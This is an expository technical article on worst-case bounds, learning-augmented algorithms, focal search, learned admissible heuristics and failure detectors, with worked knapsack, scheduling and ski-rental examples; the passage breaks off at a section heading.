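# Worst-Case Guarantees and Failure Detection for Heuristic and Learned Decision Procedures

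## Heuristics, guarantees and failure detectors

A heuristic is a fast decision rule that isn't guaranteed to find the best or correct answer. A cashier uses one when making change by reaching for the largest coin that fits, as does a courier who always drives to the nearest remaining address. Programmers wrote the classical heuristics by hand, but many newer ones are learned procedures, whose behaviour is determined by training on data. Most of these are neural networks, which use long lists of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic.

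People accept the risk of a wrong answer because certainty can take too much time or money. For a large family of problems called NP-hard, nobody knows an exact method whose running time stays manageable on every case as the problem grows. In other settings, a good method exists but is too slow or costly to run every time. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a manual for engineers, puts a specialised fast model at 10 to 70 milliseconds per decision. A large language model, which writes its answer piece by piece, typically takes between half a second and five seconds and can cost 40 to 400 times as much. The figures vary with hardware and model size, but deciding whether an email is spam rarely justifies using the slower model.

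### A rule whose failures are known

Making change with the fewest coins is NP-hard in general. The cashier's rule, which repeatedly takes the largest coin that fits, is a very well understood heuristic for this problem, but it can use more coins than necessary. *Characterization of canonical systems with six types of coins* (Suzuki and Miyashiro, 2021) gives the example of making 6 from coins worth 1, 3 and 4, where the rule uses a 4 and two 1s although two 3s would be enough.

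The rule is simple enough that we can work out every amount on which it fails. Because 4 is the largest coin, no payment can use fewer coins than the amount divided by 4, rounded up. The rule uses as many 4s as fit. If 0, 1 or 3 remains, it needs at most one more coin, so it meets that limit. If 2 remains, it needs two more coins, and if it has already used at least one 4, replacing 4 + 1 + 1 with 3 + 3 saves a coin. The rule therefore fails only on 6, 10, 14 and so on in steps of four, always by exactly one coin. Its worst ratio to the optimum is three coins to two, at the amount 6.

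A theorem by Kozen and Zaks, which Suzuki and Miyashiro use, makes it possible to test the rule for any currency. If the rule ever fails for a set of coins, the smallest failing amount is less than the sum of the two largest coins, so it is enough to check the amounts below that sum. The rule fails for India's old coins of 5, 10, 20 and 25 paise. It pays 40 paise, which is below the limit of 45, as 25 + 10 + 5, although 20 + 20 uses fewer coins. A faster method takes a number of steps proportional to the cube of the number of coin types, so it is easy to find out whether the rule always works for a given set of coins, even though finding the best change is hard in general.

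Few hand-written heuristics are this transparent. For most of the well-studied ones, theory limits how far the result can be from the optimum but doesn't identify the inputs on which the heuristic fails. In *Worst-Case Analysis of Heuristic Algorithms*, Fisher (1980) described the aim as finding the maximum deviation from the optimum that can occur when a given heuristic is applied to a given class of problems, and recommended this analysis as a companion to testing. Such proofs, which the next section explains, require a rule whose steps a person can follow and reason about.

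### A procedure whose failures nobody has described

An engineer who has a trained network's weights can replay every multiplication that led to an output, but the weights do not come with a simple description of a class of inputs, such as "amounts that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 4".

Failures are *characterised in advance* when, before the procedure is used, there is a description of the inputs on which it may fail that someone can apply without already knowing the right answer. "All the inputs on which the network is wrong" does not qualify, because applying it requires solving the problem first. A list of failures found in testing does not qualify either, because it gives no information about untested inputs.

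Could one extract the description from the weights? Sometimes, for small networks and narrow questions. In general the task is hard in the technical sense. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) concerns networks built from one of the simplest units in use, which passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. Even for two layers and a single output number, deciding whether the network can produce every possible value is NP-hard, and that question is the mirror image of a basic safety check. Compare the coins, where the corresponding question has a quick answer. (NP-hardness is itself a statement about the worst case, and particular networks may be easy to check.)

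According to *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an overview of research priorities in AI safety, formal proofs and numerical bounds cannot yet give strong assurance about how the most capable AI systems will behave, and teams who attack a system to find its weaknesses sometimes miss them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that testing before release falls short partly because some problems, such as an AI agent's reliance on outdated information, may show up only in real use.

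### Three kinds of guarantee

The word "guarantee" covers promises of very different strength, and much confusion about learned procedures comes from running them together.

A **worst-case bound** holds for every input in a stated class. For example, with coins of 1, 3 and 4, the coin rule never gives a customer more than one and a half times the minimum number of coins, whatever the amount. The proof does not depend on which amounts are common, so the bound still holds if shopping habits change.

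A **statistical guarantee** holds for most inputs drawn from a fixed distribution. Suppose an office draws 3,000 messages at random from its mail and finds that the spam filter sorted every one correctly. It can then be 95% confident that the filter misfiles fewer than 1 in 1,000 messages of that mail. The confidence level accounts for the chance of a lucky sample. The guarantee applies only to the mail sampled from, so it does not cover a new kind of scam that appears next month. (Tests for such a change, called a distribution shift, come later.) An estimated error rate without a confidence level is weaker still. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) notes that an estimate of 0.003 does not by itself show how confident one can be that the true rate exceeds a permitted 0.001, and that a single discovered failure proves only that failure is possible.

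György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, write the difference between these two promises as a difference between two quantities. Let ℓ(x) be the loss on input x, say 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Ordinary training tries to make the average of ℓ(x) small over inputs from some distribution μ. What they call exact learning asks for a small value of

sup ℓ(x), taken over all inputs x,

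which is the largest loss that any input can cause. Making this quantity small amounts to doing well on every possible distribution at once.

An average weights each input by how often it occurs, so a procedure can always be wrong on a one-in-a-million input and lose only a millionth of its score. The worst case does not depend on frequency, and if a test set contains no such input, the failure will not show up in the result.

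György and colleagues cite an experiment on simple reasoning problems in which networks answered fresh examples from the training distribution perfectly but fell to chance level on examples from another distribution, which nobody had chosen to trip them up. A good average does not imply poor performance on extremes either, as weather forecasting shows. AI models now rival or beat the leading physics-based systems on standard scores. *Beyond the record* (2026) recounts an earlier 2026 assessment, which found that AI models underestimated how often weather records would fall and by how much, with larger errors for larger margins. This looked like the expected weakness of a procedure trained on the past, but the assessment rested on single-valued forecasts. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) examined AI models that forecast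 a range of outcomes with probabilities. These beat the leading European physics-based ensemble on record-breaking heat in every region and at every forecast length considered. Good overall scores were consistent with both findings, so performance on extremes had to be measured directly. Even those measurements are only statistical evidence about heat records and do not bound the error on the next one.

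A **whole-system bound** holds for a system whatever its learned part does. The standard illustration is a skier who can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 100 and does not know how long the season will last. The skier has a forecast, perhaps from a network that nobody understands. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) works through a rule that follows the forecast halfway. Under this rule, the skier buys on day 50 if the forecast is 100 days or more, and otherwise keeps renting and buys only on day 200.

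If the forecast correctly predicts a long season, the skier pays 49 in rent plus 100 to buy, about one and a half times the optimum of 100. If it correctly predicts a short one, the skier just rents, which is optimal. When a forecast of a long season is wrong, the snow may melt on day 50, just after the purchase, and the skier pays 149 where renting throughout would have cost 50. When a forecast of a short season is wrong, the season may run past day 200, and the skier pays 299 against an optimum of 100. The skier therefore always pays less than three times the optimum, however the forecaster works. Using the forecast still raises the worst case, because a skier who ignores it and buys on day 100 never pays more than twice the optimum.

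This is also a worst-case bound, since it holds even when the forecast is as bad as possible. The bound comes from the rule around the learned part, and ordinary test scores may not reveal whether a method has such a rule. *CASP* (2026) compared two learned methods for Set Cover, the problem of finding the cheapest collection of sets that together contain every item. One method checks each learned suggestion and falls back on a classical algorithm when the check fails. The other applies a learned threshold with no check and has no worst-case bound. The two performed alike on clean problems. When the learned suggestions were deliberately corrupted, the checked method stayed within its bound in every trial, at every level of corruption.

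The same experiments show that a correct bound can be too loose to be useful for planning. On one set of benchmark problems, the proven bound was 30 times the optimal cost, but the measured excess was between 0.18% and 2.48%. On another, the bound was about 7,800 times the optimal cost, and the measured excess was around 1%.

### Failure detectors and their two errors

When a procedure has no useful bound, the remaining option is a failure detector, a test that flags an input or output on which the procedure is likely to fail. Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) built one for a drone that steers by camera with a learned controller (*Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*). When the detector fires, the drone can stop and hover before it hits anything.

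Such a detector can miss a failure by staying silent before it happens, or raise a false alarm by firing when the procedure would have been right. Farid and colleagues also distinguish failure detection from detecting unusual inputs. An unusual environment may be harmless, in which case a detector that flags it raises a false alarm.

How bad false alarms are depends on how rare failures are, and intuition handles this poorly. Take a procedure that fails on 1 decision in 1,000, with a detector that catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of good decisions. Over 100,000 decisions the expected counts are:

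| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure fails | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Procedure is right | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

If 0.1% of decisions fail, a detector that flags 90% of failures and 5% of good decisions would raise, on average, 5,085 alarms per 100,000 decisions. Of these, 90 are real, or about 1.8%. Bayes' theorem gives the same share, 0.001 × 0.9 / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.05). Catching every failure would raise the share only to 2.0%. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 0.1% of good decisions would raise it to 47%.

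*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about intrusion detection software. Its example is a small installation that logs a million records a day, of which perhaps 20 are traces of an attack. Even a detector that catches all 20 must raise false alarms on only about 1 in 100,000 records for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson expected, plausibly but without measuring it, that staff who see mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms.

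Still, a detector can be useful when only 1.8% of its alarms are correct, provided that responding to an alarm takes little effort. Suppose each alarm sends the decision to a backup procedure that is slower but correct on these cases. The backup would run on about 5% of decisions and prevent 90 of the 100 failures. At Roitman's ratios, this would add roughly 2 to 20 times the fast rule's running time, whereas using the slow method for every decision would take 40 to 400 times as long as the fast rule. The same detector would be useless if each alarm woke an engineer instead.

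Overall accuracy is a bad way to choose a detector for the same reason it is a bad way to judge the procedure. The detector in the table is wrong on 5,005 of 100,000 decisions, while one that never fires is wrong on only 100. Farid and colleagues give a toy case in which failures make up an eighth of all outcomes and the predictor with the fewest total errors, even with unlimited data, never predicts a failure. They propose measuring missed failures and false alarms separately and weighting each by how much harm it does.

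A procedure's own confidence can help detect failures only if it is lower on wrong answers than on right ones. Calibration, the property that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, does not ensure this. A model that is right on 70% of cases and reports 70% confidence on all of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 language models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents that carry out tasks with software tools. Calibration had improved noticeably in the recent models. The ability to tell successes from failures had generally improved on a set of customer-service tasks, but not noticeably on a broader set of research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse. Bailo (2026), in *System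 Switch*, found a similar separation between accuracy, calibration and usable confidence in fast decision models released in September 2026.

Anyone who replaces a hand-written rule with a trained network therefore needs to know which of the old bounds still hold, and under what assumptions. Where none holds, they need a way to detect a coming failure early enough to act, without too many false alarms.

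## How a classical worst-case bound is proved, and what it assumes

The knapsack problem is to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry, given the bag's weight limit and each item's weight and value. The problem is NP-hard. Fisher used it as the running example in the 1980 review, and it suits the purpose well because a short proof is enough to establish a useful guarantee for a simple rule that starts with none.

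The obvious heuristic, the greedy rule, sorts the items by value per unit of weight and goes down the list, packing each item that still fits. Suppose the bag can carry 100 and there are two items, one of weight 1 and value 2, the other of weight 100 and value 100. The rule packs the small item first because it is worth 2 per unit of weight and the large one only 1. The large item then no longer fits, so the rule ends with a value of 2 where 100 was available. It would still end with 2 if the bag's capacity and the large item's weight and value were all a million, or any larger number, so it guarantees no fixed share of the optimum, however small.

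### Proving a bound of one half

The rule can be repaired with a small change, which is to compare the greedy packing with the most valuable single item and keep whichever is worth more. The result is always worth at least half the optimum. Lawler used this fact as the starting point for more accurate methods in a chapter of *Interfaces between Computer Science and Operations Research* (Lenstra, Rinnooy Kan and Van Emde Boas, 1978).

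Any such proof has to compare the packing with the optimum, which is unknown. We therefore compare the packing's value with an upper bound on the optimum that is easy to compute. For the knapsack problem, we get such a bound by allowing items to be divided, so that a third of an item has a third of its weight and a third of its value. This version of the problem is called the fractional relaxation.

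Number the items in greedy order and write v₁, v₂ and so on for their values. Pack them whole in that order until one of them, item k, does not fit. (If they all fit, the packing is optimal.) Let G = v₁ + … + vₖ₋₁ be the value packed so far. If cutting is allowed, the best thing to do now is to fill the remaining space with a piece of item k. Swapping any part of this packing for an equal weight of something else cannot raise the value, because everything left over is worth no more per unit of weight. Call the value of this cut packing F. Then:

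- The optimum is at most F, because a packing of whole items is still allowed when cutting is.
- F is less than G + vₖ, because the cut packing contains only a piece of item k.
- The greedy packing is worth at least G, and the best single item is worth at least vₖ.

The optimum is therefore less than G + vₖ. The larger of G and vₖ is at least half their sum, so the better of the two packings is worth more than half the optimum.

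One half is the best ratio that can be proved for this rule. For example, suppose a bag can carry 100, and the items are one of weight 51 and value 52 and two of weight 50 and value 50. The greedy rule packs the item worth 52, and then neither of the others fits. No single item is worth more, so the rule ends with 52, while the other two items fit together and are worth 100. Larger numbers in the same pattern bring the rule's share of the best value as close to one half as we like.

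The guaranteed ratio improves with more computation. Fisher, in another chapter of the volume edited by Lenstra and colleagues, describes a method that tries every starting set of up to k items and completes each one greedily. It guarantees k/(k + 1) of the optimum, which is 90% for k = 9, but the number of steps for that k grows as the tenth power of the number of items. Lawler's methods round the values to a coarser scale so that an exact algorithm runs fast, and they reach any chosen accuracy with far less computation.

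### Ratios for other problems

Fisher names Graham's scheduling paper, *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies* (1966), as probably the first worst-case analysis of a heuristic. It considers m identical machines that take jobs from a list. Some jobs must wait for others to finish, and whenever a machine is free, it starts the first job on the list that is ready. Whatever the order of the list, the last job finishes within 2 − 1/m times the shortest possible time. For two machines this ratio is 1.5, and three jobs of 1, 1 and 2 hours reach it, since starting with the two short jobs takes 3 hours and starting with the long one takes 2. The proof again uses quantities that anyone can compute, because no schedule can take less time than the total work divided by m, or than the longest chain of jobs that must wait for one another.

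For Set Cover with equally priced sets, Johnson (1974), in *Approximation Algorithms for Combinatorial Problems*, analysed the rule that repeatedly takes the set containing the most uncovered items. If no set has more than k items, the rule uses at most

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k

times the smallest possible number of sets. This sum is never more than ln k + 1, and for k = 1,000 it is about 7.5. So there is no constant ratio that holds for all sizes, but the ratio grows slowly. Johnson also constructed inputs that reach it.

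For some problems, no fast heuristic can guarantee a constant ratio unless P = NP, which would mean that fast exact methods exist for a huge family of problems for which nobody has found one. Sahni and Gonzalez (1976), in *P-Complete Approximation Problems*, showed this for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. The proof starts with a map of n cities on which only some pairs have a road between them, and asks whether a round trip can visit every city once by road. That question is NP-hard. The proof then assigns every road a length of 1 and every missing road a length greater than r × n, where r is the heuristic's guaranteed ratio. If a round trip by road exists, the shortest trip has length n, so the heuristic must return one no longer than r × n. If none exists, every trip must use a missing road and is therefore longer than r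 × n. The length of the heuristic's answer would thus settle the NP-hard question.

This argument works only if the distances can be chosen arbitrarily. If a detour through a third city is never shorter than the direct route, as on a real map, Christofides' heuristic always finds a tour at most 50% longer than the shortest one. Whether a heuristic has a useful bound can therefore depend on which inputs are allowed.

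### Are worst-case ratios too pessimistic?

Lenstra and Rinnooy Kan, in their chapter of the 1978 volume, conceded that people may accuse performance guarantees of being "overly pessimistic". Their example was the simplex method, a standard algorithm for finding the best value of a linear formula under linear constraints. Its running time grows exponentially on certain contrived inputs, but in practice is usually proportional to the number of constraints. Anyone who chose algorithms by their worst case alone would have rejected it. The loose Set Cover bounds in *CASP* raise the same doubt about guarantees on solution quality. Graham ended the 1966 paper by asking how typical the bad examples were, and noted that very little work had been done on the question.

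In *Worst-Case Analysis of Memory Allocation Algorithms*, Garey, Graham and Ullman (1972) studied bin packing, where the aim is to fit items of various sizes into as few equal bins as possible. First Fit, which puts each item into the first bin with room for it, can use about 1.7 times as many bins as necessary. If it takes the items from largest to smallest, the ratio falls to at most 1.25 for large inputs. They argued for analysing the worst case rather than the average because the same algorithm serves many applications, and usually nobody knows the distribution of its inputs. They also expected that whatever makes a rule fail badly on contrived inputs would also make it perform somewhat worse on ordinary ones. In experiments with random item sizes, rules that sorted the items first did substantially better than those that didn't. This supports using worst-case ratios to rank algorithms,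 though the evidence comes from one problem and one distribution.

Fisher considered worst-case proofs, average-case analysis and computational tests "complementary rather than competitive". An average-case proof assumes a distribution of inputs, and a test covers only the inputs it includes. Worst-case bounds can also be much tighter when they take properties of the input into account. In the version of the knapsack problem that allows any number of copies of each item, the greedy rule guarantees only half the optimum in general. But if at least m copies of the heaviest item would fit, it guarantees m/(m + 1) of the optimum, which is above 99% when no item weighs more than 1% of the capacity.

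A user can also compute a bound after the rule has run. Dividing the packing's value by F gives a fraction of the optimum that the packing is certain to reach. In the two-item example at the start, the repaired rule packs a value of 100 and F is 2 + 99 = 101, so the user knows the packing is within 1% of the optimum without having to compute the optimum.

Bad inputs also show whether a proven ratio could be improved. People used to construct them by hand, but *The Art of Being Difficult* (2026) found new ones using automated search, which a later section covers.

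Most learned procedures, though, have test scores but no worst-case result. Listing what the knapsack proof relied on helps explain why.

### The premises of the proof

1. **A fixed rule with known steps.** The proof follows the rule down a sorted list to the first item that does not fit.
2. **A stated class of inputs.** Values and weights are positive, and every item fits into the empty bag. Without that last condition, the most valuable single item might not be a legal packing.
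3. **An objective that can be computed.** The value of a packing is a sum.
4. **A computable bound on the optimum.** This is F.
5. **An invariant that links each step to the bound.** An invariant is a statement that remains true throughout a procedure. Here, as long as every item fits, the bag holds only items that the best cut packing also holds in full. The two part company at item k, so the value at stake is less than that of one item.

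Johnson formally defines an optimisation problem as a set of inputs, a set of possible solutions for each input, and a number that measures each solution. Stating a worst-case ratio requires all three, and proving one also requires the rest of the list.

### A network trained to pack the bag

Suppose an engineer trains a neural network on thousands of solved knapsack problems to select items. The class of inputs, the objective and F stay the same, because they don't depend on how the problem is solved. We can still add up the values of the items the network packs and divide by F.

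A trained network's rule is also fixed, since its weights no longer change. But its steps are known only as arithmetic, and the invariant is missing. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average error on the examples, and does not tie the numbers inside the network to F. Good results on the training sample therefore do not prove that the network will do well on the rest of the input class. *Provably Good Solutions to the Knapsack Problem via Neural Networks* (Hertrich and Skutella, 2020) says of earlier work that using networks as heuristics makes it "virtually impossible" to give meaningful worst-case guarantees.

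They also showed that a worst-case bound can be proved for a neural network. They set the network's weights by hand so that it carries out a known exact algorithm for the knapsack problem, with some rounding to save space. For n items and a layer width of w, it computes a value of at least 1 − O(n²/√w) times the optimum on every input, where O( ) hides a constant factor. The proof works because they chose what every unit computes. However, keeping the relative error within ε requires a width that grows as n⁴/ε². For 100 items and an error of 10%, that is 10 billion, before the constant factor.

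A procedure can be hard to understand even when training produces readable steps. FunSearch, a system published in 2023, has a language model write and rewrite short programs and keeps the ones that score best. For bin packing, it produced programs that beat the standard heuristics on the distributions used to develop them. Herrmann and Pallez (2025) analysed these programs in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* and found them "largely opaque even to domain experts", although the code is readable. One program subtracts from each bin's score the score of the neighbouring bin in the list, and Herrmann and Pallez needed several sets of experiments to work out what this did.

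The simplest of the programs is short enough to analyse by hand. FunSearch developed it on 20 lists of items with sizes between 20 and 100, for bins of capacity 150. On long lists of such items, it does about 2% better on average than Best Fit, the rule that uses the fullest bin with room. The program puts an item into an open bin only if that would leave at most 7 units of space or more than 21, and otherwise it starts a new bin. This makes sense when no item is smaller than 20, because a gap of 15, for example, could never be filled.

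But the rule breaks the invariant behind First Fit's bound, which is that an item gets a new bin only when it fits into no open one. If every item has size 66, a bin with one item has 84 units left, and a second item would leave 18, so the program starts a new bin for every item. First Fit would put two in each bin, which is optimal, so the program uses twice as many bins as necessary. A list like this is very unlikely under the distribution used for development, so the problem doesn't show up in the average score. The program's readable steps made this failure easy to find, but they did not provide a bound.

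In a few cases, the missing premises do hold for a trained network. The best example is finding shortest routes from a starting point in a graph, which is a set of points joined by links of given lengths. The standard Bellman–Ford algorithm keeps an estimate of each point's distance from the start and improves it in rounds by checking whether a route through a neighbour is shorter. Its invariant is that after K rounds, no estimate exceeds the length of the shortest route with at most K links.

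*Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) proves a worst-case bound for a network with K layers, each of which takes a minimum over neighbours much as a round of Bellman–Ford does. The training set has only K + 1 specially chosen examples, and the training loss includes a penalty on large weights. If the loss is within ε of its lowest possible value, for any ε below 1/2, then the network's estimate of a K-step distance x is off by at most ε(x + 1) on every graph, whatever its size. With ε = 0.1, a distance of 9 is off by at most 1.

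The penalty also matters in practice. In an experiment in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (2025), a network trained on two rounds of Bellman–Ford reached a test loss of 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it. *MINAR* (2026) recovered the Bellman–Ford steps from the weights of a trained network. All of this work started with a known fast exact algorithm and used a network whose structure was chosen to match it. Nobody has a comparable theorem for a network that learned its own method of solving a problem, which is where a bound would be most useful.

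### A language model with an open-ended task

Now suppose a small charity asks a language model how it should reorganise its finances. Here the difficulties begin well before the invariant.

In most systems of this kind, the model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and the system draws one at random, so the same input can produce different outputs. Johnson's framework handles rules that leave some choices open by counting the worst output the rule could choose. If every piece of text has a nonzero probability, that output is the worst advice anyone could write. An operator can switch the randomness off. The rule is then fixed, but its steps are known only as arithmetic. If the model also looks things up online, its answer depends on websites that may change.

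It is easy to define the class of inputs exactly, as every text up to a certain length, but that includes nonsense and instructions written to mislead the model, and a bound that covered all of it would probably be too weak to use. The charity cares about sensible questions from organisations like itself, and nobody has defined those in a way that a proof could use.

There is no formula for the quality of financial advice either, so there is no optimum for which to compute a bound. A developer can substitute a score, such as a second model's rating, but a bound on the score would not show how well the score tracks good advice. Even a clear objective may not be enough. The speed of a computer program is easy to measure, yet for most tasks nobody knows how fast the best possible program would be. There is no known invariant to use either. Each step adds a piece of text to the answer, and nobody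 has identified a property that every step preserves and that implies the finished advice is sound.

Much of this trouble comes from the task. If someone asks the same model to pack a knapsack, the objective is again a sum and F is an upper bound on the optimum, even though the model's steps are just as opaque. A simple program could then check that the model's packing fits, compute the greedy packing and the best single item, and keep the best of the three. The proof above would then guarantee at least half the optimum, whatever the model proposed. Bounds for decisions made before the whole input is known, like the skier's, take more work to prove.

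## Bounds that hold whatever a learned component predicts

Route planners and puzzle solvers both need to find the shortest path from a start to a goal through many intermediate states. The standard method is A*, which Hart, Nilsson and Raphael published in 1968. It keeps a list of states it has reached but not yet explored. For each state n on the list, it adds g(n), the length of the shortest path to n found so far, to h(n), an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. It then explores the state with the lowest total, f(n) = g(n) + h(n), by adding that state's neighbours to the list. It stops when the goal has the lowest total.

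An estimate is *admissible* if it never exceeds the true remaining cost. A* always returns a lowest-cost path when its estimates are admissible. Straight-line distance is admissible on a road map. For a puzzle such as Rubik's Cube, a trained network can often estimate the remaining moves more accurately than traditional methods, but it sometimes overestimates.

Suppose one route to the goal goes through A and has length 5 + 5, and another goes through B and has length 6 + 6. With exact estimates the totals are 10 and 12, and A* takes the route through A. If a network estimates the remaining distance from A as 8 instead of 5, A's total becomes 13. A* then explores B first, reaches the goal at a total of 12 and stops. The overestimate of 3 has led A* to return a path 2 longer than the shortest one.

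### The loss is at most the largest overestimate

Suppose that h never exceeds the true remaining cost by more than e, that h is 0 at the goal, and that A* revisits a state whenever it finds a lower-cost path to it. Then A* returns a path that costs at most C + e, where C is the cost of a minimum-cost path.

1. At the moment A* stops, walk along a cheapest path from the start to the first state that A* has not yet explored at its lowest cost. Call this state n. A* has explored everything before n on the path at its lowest cost, so n is on the list and g(n) is the true cost of reaching it.
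2. The true remaining cost from n is C − g(n). So h(n) is at most C − g(n) + e, and f(n) is at most C + e.
3. The goal has the lowest total on the list, so its total is at most f(n). Because h is 0 at the goal, that total is just the cost of the path found.

With e = 0, this is the classical guarantee. The state n always lies on an optimal path, so overestimates elsewhere don't weaken the bound. *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A** (Futuhi and Sturtevant, 2025) proves the theorem in this form, which tightens an older bound that added up errors along the whole path.

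The theorem applies to any network, but nobody knows e for a typical one. Computing e requires comparing the network's estimate with the true remaining cost at every state, and Rubik's Cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ states. A test set gives only the largest overestimate among the states it contains.

### Focal search

In 1982, Pearl and Kim described a search that avoids the problem by splitting the two roles of h between two functions. An admissible estimate, usually hand-written, determines which states the search may explore next, and any function, including a network, can set the order in which it explores them.

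The search computes f with the admissible estimate and finds the lowest value on the list, f_min. It then forms a focal list of the states whose f is at most w × f_min, where w is a factor the user chooses, such as 1.25. The network picks a state from the focal list, and the search stops when that state is the goal.

The resulting path costs at most w times the optimum. f_min never exceeds C, by the argument above with e = 0. The goal was on the focal list when the search picked it, so its cost was at most w × f_min, and so at most w × C. The proof does not depend on the network's predictions, so the bound holds even if the network is inaccurate or was trained by an adversary.

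In the example, let the admissible estimate be 4 at both A and B. The totals are then 9 and 10, and with w = 1.25 the limit is 1.25 × 9 = 11.25, so the search may explore either. If the network ranks B first, the search reaches the goal at a cost of 12. This is above the limit, so the search cannot stop there and has to explore A, where it finds the path that costs 10.

*Exploiting Learned Policies in Focal Search* (Araneda, Greco and Baier, 2021) illustrates why the guarantee matters. If a network picks an optimal move in a sliding-tile puzzle 95% of the time, following its choice at every step would complete an optimal 50-move solution with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.077. The paper instead uses such networks to order the focal list. One ordering puts first the paths that depart least often from the network's top-ranked moves, because departures are unlikely to be right. If the network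 is 90% accurate, each state offers four moves and only one is optimal (a simplifying assumption), every departure makes a path 27 times less likely to be the start of an optimal solution. With networks more than 80% accurate, focal search explored fewer states and found better solutions than weighted A*, an older method that multiplies h by w and has the same guarantee. Less accurate networks made the search slower, but its solutions still stayed within the bound.

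The search can still take a long time, though. *Revisiting Bounded-Suboptimal Safe Interval Path Planning*, a 2020 paper on route planning, notes that a version of focal search for moving obstacles may take time exponential in the number of states, because it can explore the same state repeatedly. A search with a guaranteed bound on solution quality may therefore run out of time and return nothing.

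One cause of slow searches is that the guidance keeps leading to states that don't raise f_min. The limit then doesn't rise either, and better states just above it stay off the focal list. *Probabilistic Focal Search* (Vu Duc, Le Huu and colleagues, 2026) tests a simple remedy. On a random 30% of steps, the search explores the state with the lowest f instead of following the guidance. That state is always on the focal list, so the bound still holds. On sliding-tile puzzles, with hand-written guidance and limits on time and memory, the share of searches that finished rose from 44.3% to 83.6%. On a set of 50-city tours with w = 2, both versions solved every problem, so the remedy only added work, and the searches took nearly twice as long.

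### Can a network learn never to overestimate?

A user who wants an optimal path, rather than one within 25% of optimal, needs an admissible estimate. Several groups have tried to train one.

Futuhi and Sturtevant worked with Rubik's Cube, where a classical way to build admissible estimates is to consider only the eight corner pieces. These have 88,179,840 arrangements, few enough to compute and store the exact number of moves needed to solve each. Solving the whole cube also solves the corners, so this number never exceeds the number of moves the whole cube needs. The table takes up 44 megabytes, and they trained a much smaller network to reproduce it. Ordinary training treats overestimates and underestimates alike, but their training objective gives partial credit for predictions below the number in the table and none for predictions above it.

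| Estimate for the corner pieces | Size (MB) | Average estimate | Share overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | 44 | 8.76 | 0 |
| Network, new objective | 1.9 | 8.76 | 3 in 10 million |
| Network, ordinary objective | 1.9 | 8.76 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Compressed table | 1.9 | 6.84 | 0 |

A higher average means better guidance, so the network is far more useful than a compressed table of the same size. Futuhi and Sturtevant call it fully admissible for the corners, but a rate of 3 in 10 million would still be about 26 of the 88 million arrangements. For a larger table covering seven edge pieces, the reported rate is roughly 10,000 arrangements.

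The gap is easy to close here because the full table lists every right answer. One could run the finished network on all 88 million arrangements and take the largest overestimate as a proved value of e, or store the 26 exceptions with the network and correct them. Either way, the guarantee would come from the exhaustive check rather than the training.

Most problems have no such table, so Sahay (2026), in *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search*, trained networks without one, penalising overestimates 100 times as heavily as underestimates. To add a safety margin, Sahay then scrambled each puzzle 10,000 times with a known number of random moves, found the largest amount by which the network's estimate exceeded the number of moves, and subtracted that amount from every estimate.

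The margin can be too small even for the states used to set it. Random moves often cancel out, so a puzzle scrambled with eight moves may be only four moves from its solution. If the network estimates six, it overestimates by two, but the procedure compares six with the scramble length of eight and records no error. Sahay calls this margin conservative, but it errs in the unsafe direction. The tests on the 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube also compared estimates with the scramble length, so their 100% pass rate does not show that the estimates were admissible.

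Comparing the estimates with true costs would remove this flaw but still would not prove that the network never overestimates. If a test of 10,000 random states finds no overestimate, we can be 95% confident that the network overestimates on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 states of the kind sampled. The 2 × 2 × 2 cube has some 3.7 million states, so even if the sample were drawn uniformly from all of them, the network could still overestimate on up to about 1,100. The states that A* compares also depend on its earlier choices, so they are not a random sample, and one overestimate on the optimal path can be enough to make it return a suboptimal solution. Sahay acknowledges that the validation gives no universal guarantee.

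The same work includes one proof, for a 3 × 3 version of Lights Out, a game of switching off lamps. This version has only 512 states, and Sahay computed the true cost of each. The specially trained network never overestimated it, while a network trained in the ordinary way did so on 13.48% of the states. Oddly, the ordinary network had made no overestimates in the random tests on this puzzle. The ten thousand scrambles in those tests should reach most of the 512 states, so bad luck in sampling is an unlikely explanation, and Sahay does not offer another.

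### When both answers can be computed first

The program at the end of Section 2 keeps the best of three knapsack packings, one of them a language model's. The same approach works for harder problems when the whole input is known in advance. *Learning-Augmented Approximation for Unrelated-Machines Makespan Scheduling* (Baba, Bampis and Mitropoulos, 2026) applies it to assigning jobs to machines when each job may take a different time on each machine. A classical algorithm always finds a schedule at most twice as long as the shortest possible, and guaranteeing a factor below 1.5 is NP-hard. The paper's method builds many schedules around a prediction of where the longest jobs should go, adds the classical schedule to the candidates and returns the shortest. The result is never more than twice the optimal length, whatever the prediction, and with an accurate prediction it comes as close to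 the optimum as the user wishes.

A skier deciding each morning whether to rent or buy can't do this, because they will have spent the money by the time they know which plan was better.

### Ski rental with a forecast

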